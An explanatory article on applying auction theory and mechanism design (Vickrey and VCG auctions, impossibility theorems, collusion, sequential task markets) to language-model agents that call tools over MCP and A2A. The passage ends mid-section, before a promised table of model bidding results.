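# Game-theoretic guarantees for language-model agents that use external tools

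## Tool-calling agents described as players in a game

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a task and a set of outside tools, such as a search engine, a payment service or a machine that runs code, and lets the model choose which tool to use next. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of each party's choice depends on what the others choose. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, starts from a desired result and looks for rules that would produce it. Economists and computer scientists have proved guarantees in both fields, for example that no bidder gains by lying in a particular auction, that a stable outcome exists in a particular kind of game, or that selfish use of a particular network wastes at most a certain share of what a planner could achieve.

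Game-theoretic theorems are relevant to tool-calling agents because these agents now interact with one another. An agent that books a courier competes with other agents for the same vans, and the company behind the booking tool has its own interest in which van gets the job. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging economic layer in which agents transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight, and considers auctions as a way to divide resources within it. Whether an auction theorem holds there depends on how closely the agents match the theorem's definition of a player.

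### What happens in a tool call

A language model produces text, so when an agent checks the weather, the model writes a structured request and the program around the model carries it out. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardizes the format of these exchanges.

The host, which is the program the user runs, first requests a list of tools from each connected server. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The host adds this list to the model's context, the text the model works from. The official specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), illustrates the next steps with a tool named get_weather that takes a location as its only input. The model selects the tool and enters "New York". The host sends the request to the server, which runs the function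 and returns a short text reporting 72°F and partly cloudy conditions. The host adds that text to the context, and the model then either answers the user or makes another call. In a long task, this cycle repeats, and the model bases each choice on a context that includes the earlier results.

The specification describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing them, although it recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. The model chooses tools largely based on text that their suppliers wrote. The specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations (optional notes on how it behaves) as untrusted unless they trust the server.

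Tool calling happens on a large scale. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced its current version in July, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) found 124,267 distinct servers across 17 marketplaces and extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from the servers' source code.

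A second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, covers how one agent hands work to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects. An Agent Card lists who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it. A Task is a unit of work with a state, such as working, completed or rejected. Messages carry the conversation, and an Artifact is whatever the task produced. A2A treats the other agent as opaque. A planning agent that delegates a route to a delivery company's agent sees that agent's card, a task number and a series of states, but not its tools, memory, model or plan. The other side writes the card, and Ghumare remarks that its examples of what the agent can do read more like product copy than documentation.

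Both standards cover only the exchange itself. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project states in its overview that MCP covers only the exchange of context and "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs". Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) note in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that MCP and A2A specify transport and discovery, but that neither ensures that a negotiation between two agents ends efficiently, leaves both sides better off than no deal, or resists manipulation. An A2A task can reach the state "completed" even when the bargain is terrible. This is arguably not a defect, since email does not guarantee fair contracts either. But if the protocols do not address negotiation outcomes, Albayaydh and Zhao argue, whatever behaviour agents happen to show will become standard practice as adoption grows.

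### One slot and three agents

MCP requires servers to limit the rate of calls, which makes a simple example of a strategic problem. Suppose that a server can accept one more call in the current minute and that three agents want it. Each acts for a different principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it works. The call is worth 90 cents to the principal of agent A, 65 to that of agent B and 40 to that of agent C. A minute later the call is worth nothing to any of them. (The three numbers come from a test auction in Albayaydh and Zhao.)

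The *players* are A, B and C. An *action* is a move open to a player, here a message to the server, and a *strategy* is a complete plan that specifies an action for whatever information the player might have. A player's *type* is its private information about itself; A's type is the number 90, which is hidden from the server. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, so that a theorist can describe a player as maximizing the expected value of that number. For A, the utility of getting the slot at price *p* is 90 − *p*, and the utility of missing it is 0. A *mechanism* is the set of rules that turns the players' messages into an outcome and payments. *Social welfare* is the sum of utilities, *W* = *u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ.

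| Who gets the slot | Social welfare | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 100% |
| B | 65 | 72% |
| C | 40 | 44% |
| One of the three, by equal lottery | 65 on average | 72% |
| Nobody | 0 | 0% |

The table omits payments because they cancel. If A pays the server's operator 30, A keeps 60 and the operator has 30, so the total is still 90 as long as the sum includes the operator. The price affects only how the gain is divided, so efficiency depends on who gets the slot.

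If the server knew the valuations, it would simply serve A. It doesn't. A first-come rule favours the agent with the fastest connection, which may well be C. Suppose instead that the operator asks each agent to report a number from 0 to 100, gives the slot free of charge to the highest, and breaks ties at random. Since a high report costs nothing, all three report 100. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In symbols, with *s*\* for the equilibrium strategies and *s*₋ᵢ\* for those of everyone except player *i*,

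*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*, *s*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ\*) for every player *i* and every alternative *s*ᵢ.

Agent A wins one time in three and so expects 30. If it honestly reports 90 while the others report 100, it never wins and gets 0. B and C would also do worse by changing their reports, so all three reporting 100 is an equilibrium, and it is the only one. But an equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good result, and this one does no better than a lottery, yielding 65 on average when 90 was available. Mechanism design tries to fix this by changing the rules, most famously with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges the winner the loss it causes the others.

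### What a tool is in the game

Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) sort the research on interacting language models by players, strategies, payoffs and information in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Tool use fits this scheme fairly easily, since a tool call is an action and its result is information.

Tool-calling agents fit the textbook account of actions and information imperfectly. A textbook game lists each player's possible actions, but Hao and colleagues point out that a language-model agent acts through text, so its possible moves are combinatorial and open-ended. A tool's input schema can restrict them. Albayaydh and Zhao give each agent a single tool for sending messages, which accepts only messages of the right form, such as an offer or an acceptance with the required fields. A textbook signal changes a player's beliefs but not its preferences. A tool's output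 enters the same context as the principal's instructions and may also change how the agent ranks outcomes, which makes its preferences prompt-dependent.

A tool's role in the game depends on who runs it and why. In the 90/65/40 example, the tool is a shared resource, and one agent's use of it leaves another worse off. Elsewhere, tools are competing products. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools, from different servers, that all send an email through Gmail, and they estimate that 98.5% of tools have at least one functional alternative. That estimate is somewhat uncertain, since in their own check 85% of the pairs they had grouped together were comparable. The suppliers of those 18 tools also become players once they gain from an agent's choice. But nearly a quarter of the capabilities in the survey are each provided by a single tool, whose supplier has no rival within the surveyed market to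 keep it honest or its prices low.

A tool can also run the auction, collecting the bids and announcing the winner. One server can combine these roles. The server in the example owns the scarce slot and would also run any auction for it. If its operator keeps the proceeds, the operator has a financial interest in the outcome.

### Who the player is

So far we have treated A, B and C as players without saying what they are. Each agent combines a trained model, which may underlie thousands of agents at once, a prompt that sets the goal for this copy of the model, and a principal who wrote or commissioned the prompt and bears the gain or loss. To apply game theory, we must assign the utility function to one of these three, and the choice changes the content of the theorems.

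Albayaydh and Zhao define a player as a language model whose system prompt encodes a private valuation, so A values the slot at 90 because its prompt contains that number. This is convenient for experiments because the researcher wrote the valuation and can compare it with the bid. A theorem on truthful bidding then means that an agent pursuing the valuation in its prompt cannot gain by reporting a different one. But under this definition, welfare is the sum of the valuations written in the prompts. If A's principal typed 90 carelessly and the call is really worth 30, the theorem still holds, but even a flawless mechanism will give A the slot and destroy 35 cents of value that B's principal would have had.

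An economist would be inclined to treat the principal as the player and the agent as an instrument. The principal's strategy is then the choice of a model and a prompt. Zhu's LLM-Nash framework, as Hao and colleagues summarise it, partly takes this approach. Its strategies are the prompts that guide a model's reasoning, and its equilibria are defined over those prompts and can differ from the classical Nash outcome of the same game. If the principal is the player, the theorem on truthful bidding becomes advice to the principal to put the true valuation in the prompt.

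That advice is sound only if the agent bids the valuation it is given. If a model habitually bids a tenth below the figure in its prompt, a principal who values the slot at 90 should write 100. The auction still rewards truthful bids, but the principal does best by giving the agent a false valuation. Albayaydh and Zhao found that two models in the same auction differed markedly in how faithfully they bid their valuations, so this problem could arise in practice. They warn that a company that swaps the model behind its agents could change the incentive properties of every negotiation those agents conduct, with no signal at the protocol level.

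The remaining candidate for the player is the model itself, which is the hardest to work with. It is unclear what its utility would be. Training does leave tendencies that no principal asked for. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest, for example, that models trained on human approval may concede too early in a negotiation because they have learned to be agreeable. But such a tendency is far from a utility function. It is also unclear how to count the players. If A, B and C all run on one model with the same instructions, a change to the model changes all three bids, so the test for a Nash equilibrium, in which one player changes strategy while the others keep theirs, no longer applies cleanly.

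Counting the players is also difficult when one principal owns several agents. If the winner of the slot pays the second-highest bid and the same company owns A and B, the company can have B bid 0 so that A wins and pays 40 instead of 65. If the players are the agents, this is collusion between two of them, which the standard truthfulness theorem does not rule out. If the players are the principals, the company is a single player with two bids, and a theorem about players with one bid each does not apply. It seems best to treat the model with its prompt as the player when the question is how agents behave, and to count the principals' gains when the question is whether an outcome is good.

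### What the guarantees assume

Albayaydh and Zhao call the guarantees of mechanism design "real but conditional". Each theorem guarantees its result only if certain conditions hold. If a condition fails, the result may still occur, but the theorem is no longer a reason to expect it. The conditions are much the same from one theorem to the next.

The designer has to know what the players can do. A proof that no player gains by deviating covers only the deviations in the mathematical model. If the model omits them, the proof does not cover actions such as opening a second account or writing to another player and offering to split the savings. It is hard to list every possible action for tool-using agents, since a server's tools may change over time and the A2A protocol deliberately hides each agent's tools from the other.

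The proof that bidder A cannot gain by bidding 70 instead of 90 compares the two outcomes using the same utility function, so A's utilities have to stay fixed. If the wording of the auction's instructions changes A's valuation from 90 to 75, there is no longer a single utility function for comparing the outcomes.

The expression 90 − *p* also assumes that the slot's value and the price are in the same unit, and adding A's utility to B's assumes that this unit means the same for both. Economists call such utilities quasi-linear. An agent with a fixed allowance of credits that it cannot save or spend elsewhere does not have quasi-linear utility. The assumption matters because, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s, when a rule must choose among three or more alternatives and players may rank them in any way, only a dictatorship makes honesty always the best policy. Albayaydh and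 Zhao cite that theorem as their reason for claiming truthfulness only within restricted settings such as the single-item auction with payments.

Players must also reason well enough to find their best move. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which GPT-4 and its contemporaries often missed the best action in games with two players and two moves each, and in which changing the framing changed their choice. Those models are several generations old, so their mistakes are weak evidence about current models' abilities. The amount of reasoning required also varies by theorem. A player doesn't need to predict the others when honesty is best whatever they do, but when bargaining against a deadline it must reason backwards from the final round and trust that its opponent does the same.

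Lastly, the designer must keep to the announced rules. Suppose again that the winner pays the second-highest bid, and that the operator, who keeps the money, receives sealed bids of 90, 65 and 40 cents. The operator can invent a fourth bid of 89 and charge A, the highest bidder, 89 cents instead of 65. A sees only its own bid and the price, so it can't tell that the operator cheated. An agent that expects this has good reason to bid less than 90, so the honest bid is no longer its best one.

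## Auctions that make truthful bids the best choice

An operator that keeps to its announced rules can sell the slot from the 90/65/40 example efficiently without knowing any of the agents' valuations. It collects sealed bids, gives the slot to the highest bidder and charges that bidder the second-highest bid. This is called a second-price auction, or a Vickrey auction after William Vickrey, who published his analysis in 1961. If the agents bid their valuations, A wins, pays 65 and gains 25, while B and C pay nothing.

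Suppose B bids 65 and C bids 40. A would still win and pay 65 if it bid 70 or 100 instead of 90. If it bid 60, it would lose the slot to B and forgo the gain of 25. B would not gain by raising its bid either. A bid of 80 would still lose to A's 90, and a bid of 95 would win the slot at a price of 90, 25 more than the slot is worth to B's principal.

The same reasoning works for any number of bidders. Let *v* be one bidder's valuation and *m* the highest bid among the others.

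| | Honest bid | Bid below *v* | Bid above *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* is less than *v* | Wins and gains *v* − *m* | Same gain if the bid still exceeds *m*, otherwise 0 | Same gain |
| *m* is more than *v* | Does not win, 0 | 0 | 0 if the bid stays below *m*, otherwise wins and loses *m* − *v* |

(If *m* equals *v*, the bidder gains 0 whether it wins or not.) No false bid beats the honest one in either row, so the bidder does not need to know *m*. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom count this among the design's main virtues, since bidders have no reason to spend resources finding out what their rivals will do.

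A mechanism with this property is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible*. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives the general condition. If θᵢ is player *i*'s true type, θᵢ′ any other type it might report, θ₋ᵢ the reports of everyone else and *F* the rule that turns reports into an outcome, then

*u*ᵢ(*F*(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*F*(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) for every *i*, θᵢ, θᵢ′ and θ₋ᵢ.

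*Bayesian* incentive compatibility is weaker, because it requires the inequality to hold only on average over the other players' possible types. Both conditions concern what a player would gain from a bid, so experiments are needed to determine whether language models actually bid truthfully.

### The VCG rule and its proof

Clarke and Groves extended Vickrey's idea in the early 1970s to almost any choice that involves payments. In the resulting VCG mechanism, each player *i* reports a value *v̂*ᵢ(*x*) for every possible outcome *x*. The mechanism selects the outcome *x*\* with the highest total reported value and charges player *i*

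*p*ᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v̂*ⱼ(*x*) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v̂*ⱼ(*x*\*).

The term with the maximum is the best total the others could get without player *i*. The term after the minus sign is the total they get at the chosen outcome. In the slot auction, the others would get 65 without A and get 0 with A, so A pays 65. If the server could accept two calls instead of one, A and B would both win. The others would then get 65 + 40 = 105 without A and 65 with A, so A would pay 40. The same calculation for B gives 130 − 90 = 40, so each winner would pay the value of the call that C could not make.

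The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy is short. Fix the other players' reports and write *h* for maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v̂*ⱼ(*x*), which player *i*'s report cannot change. If that report leads to outcome *x*, player *i*'s utility is

*v*ᵢ(*x*) − *p*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ(*x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v̂*ⱼ(*x*) − *h*.

The mechanism selects *x* to maximize *v̂*ᵢ(*x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v̂*ⱼ(*x*). When player *i* reports *v̂*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ, this sum differs from player *i*'s payoff only by the constant *h*, so the mechanism selects the best available outcome for player *i*. A false report cannot increase that payoff, because it can only change which of the available outcomes is selected.

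The proof assumes that a player's valuation is fixed, because it uses the same function *v*ᵢ in the player's utility and in its honest report. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that VCG fails outright for agents whose valuations change with the prompt. The proof also assumes that utility is linear in money, because it subtracts the payment *p*ᵢ directly from *v*ᵢ(*x*).

Spending limits break this linearity, even when the limit is higher than anything the bidder would have to pay. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example with two identical radio licences. One bidder values each licence at $1 billion but cannot bid more than $1.2 billion in total. A second bids $800 million for one licence, and a third will bid either $1.1 billion for one licence or nothing. In both cases, the limited bidder's VCG payment under honest bidding would be $800 million, which is below its limit. But if the third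 bidder stays out, the limited bidder must bid less than $400 million for a single licence to win both, and if the third bidder comes in, it must bid more than $800 million to win even one. The limited bidder has no dominant strategy, because its best bid depends on what the third bidder does. A principal who caps an agent's spending as a safety measure may therefore also remove the agent's reason to bid honestly.

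Ausubel and Milgrom add that the theory assumes private values, meaning that a bidder's valuation does not depend on what other bidders know. That assumption is doubtful for a tool of unknown quality, because a high bid from a better-informed agent is evidence that the tool is good.

### Bidders that learn their own costs

The proof also assumes that a player knows its valuation when it bids. A company that sells answers from a language model often doesn't know its cost per query in advance, because the cost depends on how much text the model generates for that kind of task. Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026) designed a procurement platform for this case in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*. It uses a *reverse* second-price auction, in which sellers bid, the lowest bid wins and the winner receives roughly the second-lowest bid.

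The user sets a minimum quality, and each provider keeps a standing bid for serving one query. The platform grades every answer between 0 and 1 and excludes a provider once its average grade is clearly below the minimum. It usually gives the next query to the provider with the lowest bid, after a handicap in favour of providers it has tried less often. Occasionally it assigns a query to a rarely tried provider regardless of the bids and pays it *c*ₘₐₓ, the highest possible cost of a query. In an ordinary round, the payment to winner *i* is

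*P*ᵢ = *c*ₘₐₓ β(*m*ᵢ) + minⱼ≠ᵢ (*b*ⱼ − *c*ₘₐₓ β(*m*ⱼ)),

up to a ceiling of *c*ₘₐₓ. The minimum runs over the other providers still in contention, *b*ⱼ is provider *j*'s bid, *m*ⱼ is the number of queries it has served, and β is a margin of error that shrinks as *m*ⱼ grows. The winner's own bid does not appear in the formula. As the margins of error vanish, the payment approaches the lowest rival bid.

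A provider bids truthfully here when it bids its current estimate of the average cost. The guarantee is weaker than in a single auction because a bid now also affects which providers get later queries. Rontogiannis and colleagues prove that a provider maximizes its *worst-case* profit by bidding its estimate if it knows neither its rivals' costs and quality nor how many queries will follow. For all such a provider knows, the current query might be the last, which would make this an ordinary second-price auction. The theorem does not cover a provider that can predict demand and cares about average profit rather than the worst case.

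If all providers bid their estimates and at least two meet the quality standard, then with high probability the share of queries going to anyone but the cheapest qualified provider approaches zero as the number of queries grows. The average price approaches the second-lowest average cost among qualified providers. Convergence can be slow. The paper's best proven rate is, up to logarithmic factors, the inverse cube root of the number of queries, so halving the error can take about eight times as many queries.

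The platform was tested on 70,000 simulated queries, using recorded answers from small Llama and Qwen models. In the last pass through the questions, at least 96% of queries went to the cheapest qualified provider. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, two providers qualified at similar cost, and the user paid 10% more than the winner's cost. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, the nearest qualified rival was much more expensive, and the user paid 71% more than the winner's cost. These figures exclude the exploratory rounds, in which the user pays the maximum.

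The auction price for GPQA was 12% below the list price, but the price for GSM8K was 37% above it, so a user with school mathematics problems would have paid less at list price. The second-best provider determines the price in this kind of auction, so the price can be high even when everyone bids truthfully. Both comparisons depend on estimated costs, because the researchers had no cost data and divided list prices by 1.25 instead. They also programmed the simulated providers to bid truthfully, so the experiment tests the platform's learning and pricing rather than its incentives.

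### Why truthfulness in one call does not carry over to a chain

Suppose a principal wants a crop forecast worth 100 cents. The agent needs one call to an imagery tool, which supplies satellite pictures, and one call to an analysis tool, which interprets them. Either call alone is worth nothing. Each tool sells its calls in its own second-price auction, and the imagery auction comes first.

The agent wins the imagery for 60, then finds that a rival has bid 70 for the analysis. Because the 60 is already spent, the analysis is worth the full 100 to the agent, and its honest and best bid is 100. It wins and pays 70, bringing its total to 130 for a forecast worth 100. If it had walked away after the imagery auction, it would have lost 60 instead of 30.

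The second-price theorem holds in each auction on its own, but the agent has no fixed valuation of the imagery to report. If it knew that the analysis would cost 70, the imagery would be worth 30 to it, and it would bid 30 and lose the auction. If it expects the analysis to cost 10 with probability 2/3 and 70 with probability 1/3, the imagery is worth 2/3 × 90 + 1/3 × 30 = 70 on average. The agent can then sensibly bid 70 and win at 60, but it still loses 30 cents one time in three. Auction theorists call this the exposure problem. The agent's best bid depends on a forecast of other agents' later bids, and the second-price auction was attractive mainly because it made such forecasts unnecessary.

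A VCG auction solves the problem by selling both calls at once. The agent reports 100 for the pair and 0 for either call alone. One rival reports 60 for the imagery, and another reports 70 for the analysis. The rivals win the calls because 60 + 70 is more than 100, and the agent pays nothing. The imagery rival pays 100 − 70 = 30 and the analysis rival pays 100 − 60 = 40. The total value is 130, compared with 100 when the agent bought both calls in sequence. If the analysis rival had reported 20, the agent would have won both calls and paid 80, and it never pays more than the 100 it reported.

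This solution needs a single operator with authority over both tools, which is hard to arrange when different companies run them. Each agent must also value every combination of tools. Ten tools form 1,023 combinations, and finding the best allocation can be computationally hard. An agent often learns which tool it needs next only from the result of its last call, so it can't bid on a bundle whose contents it doesn't yet know.

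### Reselling unfinished work

Another approach is to let each agent handle one step and sell the result. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) presents a market in which an agent buys an unfinished task at auction, works on it and auctions the improved version to the next agent. The agent's profit on the step is the sale price plus any final reward, minus the purchase price and its computing cost. A reward at the end of the chain can then flow back to the agents that did the early work.

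The auction rule determines how much of a half-finished task's value goes back to the seller. Suppose the task is worth 90 to the potential buyer who values it most and 65 to the runner-up. Gemp and colleagues compared three auction rules.

| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Platform adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 65 | 90 | 25 |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| First-price | Its own bid, below 90 | The same amount | 0 |

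The seller should receive 90, because its work is worth that much to the rest of the chain. If it receives only 65, it will turn down a job that costs it 70, even though the job is worth doing. An earlier theory by Chang and colleagues (2020) closed this gap by assuming that the market contains a perfect clone of every agent. The two highest bids are then equal, and the buyer pays the full 90 without a subsidy. Gemp and colleagues explain that the best overall plan is then a Nash equilibrium among agents that each maximize profit on the current transaction.

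They object that clones leave every winner with zero profit. An agent that takes on risk for no expected return may as well stay out, and no owner would clone its own agent just to compete away its own profit. This leaves open whether a chain still works when competitors are similar but not identical.

They prefer the first-price rule, and so give up truthful bidding. An agent that bids its full valuation and pays it earns nothing, so each agent multiplies its estimated valuation by a factor between 0 and 1. A small neural network attached to each language model learns both numbers. The researchers tried four ways of setting the factor:

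- Mirror Descent lowers it after each win and raises it after each loss.
- Thompson Sampling keeps a probability distribution over the lowest factor that would have won, and draws the next factor from it at random.
- The Bayes-Optimal method uses the same distribution but picks the factor with the highest expected profit.
- PPO, a general reinforcement-learning algorithm, learns from realized profits alone.

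For the other two auction rules they fixed the factor at 1, which makes every bid truthful by construction.

The experiments tested all three rules on an artificial network of translators in which a completed task earns $1. With only one possible buyer at each step, the market failed. The lone buyer learned to bid almost nothing under the first-price rule and paid nothing under the credit-conserving rule, so the agents upstream could not cover their costs and dropped out. That left even fewer buyers for the agents before them. The second-price rule kept the chain working only with a subsidy, which reached 88 cents at one step. With two competitors at each step, Mirror Descent and PPO kept the chain working without subsidies. Thompson Sampling did badly because even a bidder with a perfectly centred estimate draws too low a factor half the time. The Bayes-Optimal method stopped exploring too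 soon. With four competitors, all four methods succeeded.

Gemp and colleagues set up a market in which agents search separate collections of invented news, journal articles and posts to answer research questions. They compared this market with a single controller that calls the same sources as tools.

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single controller, small model | 48.4% | 0.035¢ |
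| Single controller, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060¢ |
| First-price market of small models, Mirror Descent | 73.4% | 0.102¢ |
| First-price market of small models, PPO | 40.0% | 0.053¢ |

The market with Mirror Descent comes close to the larger model at about a tenth of the cost. But it also uses a central assessor, a language model that rates how useful each agent would be at the next step, and the single controller had no assessor. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the assessor rather than the auction. The bidding method also matters. As competition reduced profits, PPO treated the thinner margins as a sign of bad bids and bid too low.

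Results on other tasks were weaker. On difficult mathematics problems, an auction that decided whether to keep refining a solution reached 74.8% accuracy, against 72.6% for a prompted controller. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the market matched the small-model controller at 85% but cost about eight times as much, including the assessor. The experiments did not include malicious bidding or collusion, and the theory assumes that agents consider only the current transaction.

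### Impossibility theorems

The 25-cent subsidy in the second-price chain illustrates that when buyers and sellers both have private information, no set of rules can achieve everything a designer would want.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers choices without payments. Suppose five agents share one subscription and vote on which search tool to buy, X, Y or Z, with ties going to the earlier letter. Two vote for X and two for Y. The fifth likes Z best and Y next. An honest vote for Z would leave X the winner, so the fifth agent does better by voting for Y. By the theorem, every voting rule that can select any of the three tools, except a dictatorship, sometimes gives an agent a reason to vote dishonestly. The theorem does not apply to the slot auction because payments limit how bidders can rank the outcomes. Every bidder prefers a lower price to a higher one and is indifferent to which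 rival wins.

VCG payments need not add up to zero, which can leave a deficit. Suppose that serving a call costs a tool seller 40 cents, that the call is worth 90 cents to the buyer, and that both numbers are private. Under VCG, the buyer pays the loss it causes the seller, which is 40 cents, and the seller receives the gain it brings the buyer, which is 90 cents. Someone else has to cover the 50-cent difference, which equals the entire gain from the trade. The 90/65/40 example had no deficit because only the buyers had private information. Vickrey saw the problem in 1961. Ausubel and Milgrom quote his remark that a marketing agency using his scheme would have to pay suppliers more in total than it collected from purchasers.

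Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, showed that a cleverer payment rule cannot remove the deficit. They considered one seller and one buyer, each with a private valuation drawn independently from a continuous range. If the two ranges overlap, no mechanism has all of the following properties:

- Honest reporting is a Bayesian equilibrium.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
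- Trade takes place whenever the buyer's valuation is higher than the seller's.
- No outsider pays a subsidy.

The smallest subsidy that makes the other three possible is ∫(1 − *F*_b(*t*)) *F*_s(*t*) d*t*, where *F*_b(*t*) and *F*_s(*t*) are the probabilities that the buyer's and the seller's valuations lie below *t*. If both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 cents, the subsidy is about 16.7 cents per meeting, which equals the entire average gain from efficient trade.

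The theorem applies to two agents that haggle in free text as well as to formal auctions. This follows from the *revelation principle*. Given any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both sides for their valuations, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium and impose the result. Neither side would gain by lying, because the mediator already carries out each side's best strategy. So if no honest mechanism is efficient, no equilibrium of any other bargaining game is efficient either.

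For the 0-to-100 case, Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the best mechanism without a subsidy produces a trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25 cents. This captures about 84% of the possible gain. A simple procedure achieves it. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the seller asks for more than its cost or the buyer offers less than its valuation, and often both. For example, a seller with a cost of 40 asks for about 52 and a buyer with a valuation of 60 offers about 48, so they miss a deal worth 20 cents.

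The theorem no longer applies if one of its conditions is dropped. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had earlier found efficient mechanisms that needed no subsidy, but some participants could expect to lose by taking part. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that utility is linear in money and found cases in which two parties can trade efficiently. According to their follow-up version, large enough risk aversion or wealth effects are sufficient for this. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also lists results in which trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. The theorem therefore matters most for specialized tools with one supplier and few customers.

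### Collusion among bidders

Dominant-strategy truthfulness means that no bidder can gain by lying on its own, but bidders can still gain by lying together. In the 90/65/40 auction, A could pay B 10 cents to bid 0 and still save 15 cents, so both can profit even without a common owner. B has no reason to break the agreement, since it would have to bid more than 90 to win and would then pay 90 for something worth 65. In a first-price auction, A would have to bid low, say 41, to profit from such a deal, and B could then profitably break it by bidding 42. The second-price rule that makes honest bidding safe therefore also makes this kind of cartel stable. The amount of information an auctioneer reveals also affects collusion, as *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* shows for auctions with rising bids.

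In bundle auctions, even bidders who would lose by bidding honestly can gain by colluding. Suppose the two rivals in the crop forecast example value their single calls at only 25 each. If everyone is honest, the agent wins both calls and pays 50. But if each rival bids 100, the rivals win the calls, and each pays 100 − 100 = 0 under the VCG formula. One bidder could do the same alone by registering under two names. The operator's revenue falls from 50 to 0 even though the bids have risen. Ausubel and Milgrom, whose licence examples have the same structure, prove that these failures cannot occur if every bidder regards the items as substitutes. If the items are complements for even one bidder, some combination of rival valuations will produce these failures. Tools are often complements for agents that chain them together, since satellite pictures are of little use to an agent that cannot get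 them analysed.

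## Whether language models follow the incentives they are given

Agent A's best bid in the second-price auction is 90, but whether the language model behind A makes that bid is a separate question.

People often fail to make the best choice under such rules. The programme that matches American medical graduates to hospitals advises applicants to rank jobs in their true order of preference, which is for practical purposes their best strategy. Yet *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) reports that 17% of applicants in one survey said they had submitted a different order. It also describes a 1987 experiment by Kagel and colleagues, who told each subject what a virtual prize was worth to them and ran 30 auctions in a row. Theory predicts that the final price will equal the second-highest valuation in both sealed second-price auctions and auctions with a rising price. It did so at most 20%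 of the time in the sealed auctions and 76% of the time in the rising-price auctions.

### Why a rising clock is easier than a sealed bid

In an ascending clock auction, the operator raises the price in steps, and at each one the remaining agents decide whether to stay in or quit for good. The last agent left wins and pays the price at which its final rival quit. In the 90/65/40 example, C quits at 40 and B at 65, so A wins and pays 65. The sealed second-price auction has the same winner and price.

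Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, gave a formal account of what makes the clock easier. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if, at any point where honest play and a deviation first differ, the worst result of honest play is at least as good as the best result of the deviation:

min *u*ᵢ(honest play) ≥ max *u*ᵢ(deviation).

The minimum and the maximum each range over everything the other players might do. Ordinary dominance requires less, because it compares the two strategies one case at a time, with the other players behaving the same way against both strategies.

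The sealed auction fails this test. If A bids 90, at worst it loses and gets 0. If A bids 95, at best it gains 90, which happens when the others bid nothing. Since 0 is less than 90, the honest bid isn't obviously best. It is still best, but to see this, A has to notice that a bid of 90 would also have gained 90 against rivals who bid nothing, and then repeat the comparison for other bids its rivals might make.

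The clock auction is obviously strategy-proof. Suppose the price is 60. If A stays and plans to quit at 90, the worst it can get is 0, which is all it gets by quitting now. Once the price reaches 91, quitting still gives 0, while staying risks a loss with no chance of a gain. A never has to think through what B and C might do. Li explains that the ascending auction is the only obviously strategy-proof design among auctions that always give the item to the bidder who values it most and charge only the winner.

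The clock also makes it harder for a dishonest operator to invent a rival bid just below A's, because the operator doesn't know at what price A will quit. The operator can still plant a fake rival, but risks pushing the price past 90 and losing the sale. A's best plan is still to stay in until 90.

Obviousness may not be what helps people bid well. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021), in *Obviousness around the clock*, replicated Li's experiment with additional formats. They found that people bid better when they could see the clock and learn when rivals quit, while deciding step by step had no significant effect of its own. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) discusses a "passive clock", in which people submit a sealed bid and then watch a clock determine the outcome. This format isn't obviously strategy-proof, yet it removes about half of the difference in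 untruthful bidding between the sealed and clock auctions.

### How models bid in each format

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested five models in three-bidder auctions, using the same model for all the bidders in an auction. Each bidder received a valuation of up to $49 and an instruction to maximize expected profit. The table, from the September 2026 version of the paper, gives the average distance between actual bids and the theoretically correct bid, as a percentage of the average correct bid. In the last two columns, the bidders' valuations share a common component, so when one bidder's valuation is high, the others' are more likely to be high too.

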